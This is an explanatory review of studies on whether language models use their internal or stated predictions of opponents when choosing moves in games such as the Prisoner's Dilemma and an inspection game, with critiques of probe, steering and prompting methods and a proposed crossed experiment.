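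This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many games with known answers, while the models had no such training. A probe might also just count the opponent's past moves, which the activations record. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar program on the visible facts of the game instead of on Llama's activations. It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success at that task is weak evidence that Llama had made a prediction. But the program did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, while the probe did much better. Llama's activations must therefore contain the results of some calculation, at least about the equilibrium.

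The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best response to its internal prediction. These choices would have earned more than the model's own in about 95 per cent of games. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored more than 97 with these best responses. Best responses to the models' stated predictions would also have earned more than the models did.

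Some of this loss has nothing to do with predictions. In the paper's sample game, the model gets 9.6 or 7.9 from B and 4.2 or 4.4 from A, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If the researchers drew every payoff independently, about half of the games have an action that is better whatever the opponent does. A model doesn't need a prediction to choose well in these games, so picking the worse action isn't a failure to use one. Separate results for the other games would be a much better measure of how far models ignore what they predict.

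### Steering the prediction

To change the model's internal prediction, Sobotka and colleagues shifted its activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent, a technique called steering. They then compared the steered model's choices with those it made when it actually faced that opponent. In the two-action games, steering moved the model's choice probabilities towards the ones it had against the actual opponent in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Steering did no better than chance for GPT OSS in poker, or in The Chameleon, where it relied on the cruder readout.

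The internal prediction, or something close to it, therefore has some causal influence on the choice. The paper calls this influence weak, but a 70 per cent success rate may be near the most that steering could achieve. In half of the games, one action is better whatever the co-player does. If steering worked half the time in those games and every time in the others, it would succeed in 75 per cent of trials. The true maximum could be higher, because the models didn't always choose the better action in those games. The probe may also have found only part of what the model uses to choose, so steering that part could have a weak effect even if the model relied heavily on its prediction.

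In another experiment, models chose well without clearly identifying their opponent. The prompt said that the opponent was one of two types. In the simplest version, it gave each type's probability of choosing A. In the hardest, the types differed in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play. Probes and stated predictions identified the type less accurately in the hardest version, sometimes barely above chance. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type in 94 per cent of those games and Qwen in 86 per cent, more often than in the simplest version. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type.

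### Writing the prediction into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the prediction the probe had found into the models' prompts. This changed the models' choices a lot but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. It didn't help Llama, even though the prediction was good enough for near-perfect play. The arithmetic may have been the obstacle, because the model still had to multiply probabilities by payoffs and compare the totals without writing anything down.

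The change in choices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared prompts with the prediction to prompts without it. Any extra sentence about the opponent might change a model's choice, whatever number it contained. A stronger test would use the same sentence with two different numbers and check whether the model's choice changed with the number.

Llama's bias towards the letter A explains some of its bad choices. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the internal prediction, but gave B much lower and more variable probabilities when B was the best response. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first, so the bias wasn't towards the first option. Writing the prediction into the prompt partly corrected the bias.

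Newer models did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly had no bias towards either letter, while GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without doing so, favoured B. In the two-action games, there were only 8.5 per cent of trials in which GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by best-responding to its stated prediction. With three actions, there were 28.1 per cent, so even a slightly larger game made the model worse at using its predictions.

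### Asking GPT-4 to predict first

A model that writes down a prediction before it chooses can read that prediction when choosing. Researchers can also have commercial models write a prediction first.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested whether changing a model's prediction changes its choice, using GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players get nothing unless they pick the same option. If they match on GPT-4's favourite, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If they match on the other option, the scores are reversed. The partner was a program that alternated between the options, as people often do in this game.

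GPT-4 chose its favourite option every time, so it matched its partner in half the rounds and scored 50 points. But when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. When they told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in round 5, matched its partner in eight of the ten rounds, and scored 71 of a possible 85 points.

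This is good evidence that GPT-4 could use a prediction that it otherwise did not use. However, the new prompt also had GPT-4 go through the possible actions and their outcomes, which might have helped without any prediction. A useful control would be to have GPT-4 reason the same amount about something else, such as its own payoffs.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without telling it to predict the person's move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, players coordinated more often when GPT-4 predicted first, and the people earned about 0.7 points more per round. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores didn't change significantly.

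Better predictions don't necessarily make a model more cooperative. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers told GPT-4 that its co-player would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 defected throughout, which earned it the most points. It was more forgiving when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

### Earning more with poor predictions

*Mentalization* means working out what others believe and intend, and using this to decide what to do. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied it with a game between an employee and an employer. In each round, the employee works or shirks and the employer inspects or doesn't. The employee does better by working if an inspection is likely and by shirking if it isn't. The models played 150 rounds as the employee against a computer program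 that adapted to their choices. The researchers tested the models a year before the study appeared in August 2026.

| Model | Average earnings, ordinary prompt | Average earnings, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 cents | 27.8 cents | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 cents | 25.1 cents | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 cents | 22.4 cents | Below chance |

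All three models earned much more per round when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than a coin toss. Accurate predictions therefore can't explain the whole improvement. The paper reports no predictions made under the ordinary prompt, so we can't tell whether even GPT-4.1 had become better at predicting.

The models may have earned more because they became less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5 per cent. An employer that learns from experience will soon start inspecting an employee who nearly always shirks. When the models predicted first, they worked in 40 and 47 per cent of rounds respectively. Even a poor prediction can help in this game if it stops the model from shirking in nearly every round.

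It's also unclear whether the models were free to ignore their predictions. The methods section says that a model predicted the employer's move and then made its choice, but a figure caption says that the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If the experiment turned predictions into choices automatically, it can't show that the models act on their predictions.

Sohail and colleagues also compared several formulas to see which best described each player's choices. The most sophisticated, which they call influence play, combines two kinds of belief. A first-order belief is the employee's prediction of what the employer will do. A second-order belief is the employee's estimate of what the employer expects the employee to do. After each round, the employee updates its estimate:

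new P = P + η × (N − P) + κ × (W − Q)

P is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect. N is 1 if the employer didn't inspect in the last round and 0 if it did. W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked. Q is the employee's estimate of the chance the employer gave to the employee working. η and κ set how strongly the employee reacts to each kind of surprise.

Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 0.2, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, and the employer doesn't inspect. The first-order part raises P by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the employee worked, the second-order part adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so P becomes 0.73. The employer has just seen more work than it expected, so it has less reason to inspect next time. If the employee shirked, the second-order part subtracts 0.02, so P becomes 0.63. In both cases P is above 0.5, so the employee should shirk in the next round. If κ is 0, the employee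 learns from the employer's moves but never considers how its moves look to the employer.

Influence play best described the 67 human participants. It also best described GPT-5, even when GPT-5 wasn't told to predict. GPT-5 earned 26.6 cents per round, about as much as people did. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini predicted first, influence play became the best description of them too, while the version without κ best described DeepSeek.

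These fits don't show that the models predicted well, since influence play described Gemini even though its predictions were worse than chance. Even the formulas that fit best under the ordinary prompt didn't describe the models well. The best one for DeepSeek, which repeats whatever has worked before, would have succeeded in 66 per cent of rounds, but DeepSeek succeeded in 1 per cent. So the results don't show that the instruction moved DeepSeek from one well-defined way of thinking to another.

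The benefit also depended on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, predicting first didn't significantly change DeepSeek's overall earnings. It did make them fall less steeply as opponents reasoned more deeply, so it must have lowered earnings against the simplest opponents about as much as it raised them against the most sophisticated.

### Identifying the opponent while reasoning

If a model reasons in writing, researchers can check whether its prediction changes before its choice does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five programs. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the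 other earned nothing.

The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of five strategies its opponent was using, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table shows how often the model identified its opponent's strategy and the average probability it gave the best move, before and after reasoning.

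| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Correctly identifying the opponent helped the model most when the best response was to cooperate. The model tended to defect when it was unsure. Defecting was the right move against the random opponent, so the model lost very little by failing to identify that opponent. The best response to the copying opponent, known as tit for tat, is to cooperate. The model usually cooperated when it identified tit for tat and defected when it didn't.

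In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model's final answer misidentified tit for tat, it had given the correct answer earlier in its reasoning. The model's own moves made this mistake easier. It could see only the last ten rounds, and once it had defected a few times, tit for tat defected in return, so those rounds began to look like a game against a player who always defects. A model's choices can therefore change its later predictions, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect in a repeated game.

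Even so, the model needed only a modest suspicion that its opponent was playing tit for tat to have good reason to cooperate. The prompt gave each round a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another. During a run of mutual defection, defecting for the rest of the game is worth about 3.3 points on average. Cooperating once earns nothing in that round, but against tit for tat it restores cooperation and is worth 7 points on average. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting again is worth about 2.3. If these are the only two possible opponents, a player who wants points should try cooperating whenever it thinks tit for tat is more than about 21 per cent likely. So a model that wrongly guesses that its opponent always defects still has reason to try cooperating, unless it is fairly sure of that guess.

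Within each round, the model usually settled on which opponent it was facing before it settled on a move. Its identification stopped changing 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning for the opponent that always defected and 88 per cent of the way through for tit for tat. Its choice of move typically became final 98 per cent of the way through. Changes in the identification also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. This order fits a prediction that drives the choice, but the model could also have drawn both from the same sentences about past rounds at different speeds.

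Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested for causes by deleting single sentences and measuring the change in the model's predictions of the text that followed. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, deleting a sentence about its steady cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model identified the opponent. This shows that the written reasoning influenced later reasoning, but not whether the model's prediction of its opponent changed its choice, because the deleted sentence could have influenced either one directly. They left experiments that alter the internal prediction to later work.

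### Varying the label and the prediction separately

None of these experiments varied whether the model's co-player was a human or an AI, so they can't show whether labeling the co-player as one or the other changes a model's choices by changing its prediction. Researchers could test this with a crossed design, which varies the label and the prediction independently.

The guessing game would be a good place to start, because many models treat humans and AIs very differently in it and generosity matters little. Each prompt would describe a large group of opponents as humans or as AIs. It would also give the past average of similar players as 45 or 15, or omit it, which makes six prompts in all. If the model expects the same average again, its best response is 30 when the average was 45 and 10 when it was 15.

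The table gives the expected guesses of a model that, like many Kim tested, guesses about 20 against humans and 0 against AIs when it has no other information. The guesses in the last column are halfway between those expected under the other two explanations.

| Label | Average given | If the label changes only the prediction | If the label triggers a fixed answer | If both happen equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
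| Human | None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AI | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 45 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| AI | 45 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Human | 15 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| AI | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

When the prompt gives no average, all three explanations imply the same guesses, so experiments that vary only the label can't distinguish them. If the label works only through the prediction, it should have no effect once the prompt gives an average. If the label triggers a fixed answer, the average should have no effect and the gap should stay at 20 points.

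This would work only if the model's predictions matched the averages in the prompt. The model might predict a lower number for AIs than the stated 45, and the label would then still affect its guess through the prediction. Researchers could check by asking for the model's prediction in a separate conversation with the same prompt. They could also use groups of people and AIs that really had the same average, so that the prompt would be true.

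A similar experiment with the trust game could detect preferences. The prompt would say that receivers like this one usually return either half of the tripled money or only a fifth. A sender that cares only about its average earnings should send everything in the first case and nothing in the second, whether the receiver is labeled human or AI. If a model expected the same return from both but sent more to humans, the label must have changed something other than its prediction, such as its generosity or how much risk it would accept.

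The crossed design could also mislead, because a model might normally answer "20 for humans, 0 for AIs" from memory but switch to calculating when the prompt gives it an average. Its guesses would then match the first explanation even though it made no prediction in ordinary play. With an open model, researchers could leave out the average, keep the "human" label and replace the model's internal prediction with the one it forms under the "AI" label. If the label works through that prediction, the guess should fall from about 20 towards 0. A guess that stayed at 20 would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have missed the part of the activations that the model uses to choose.
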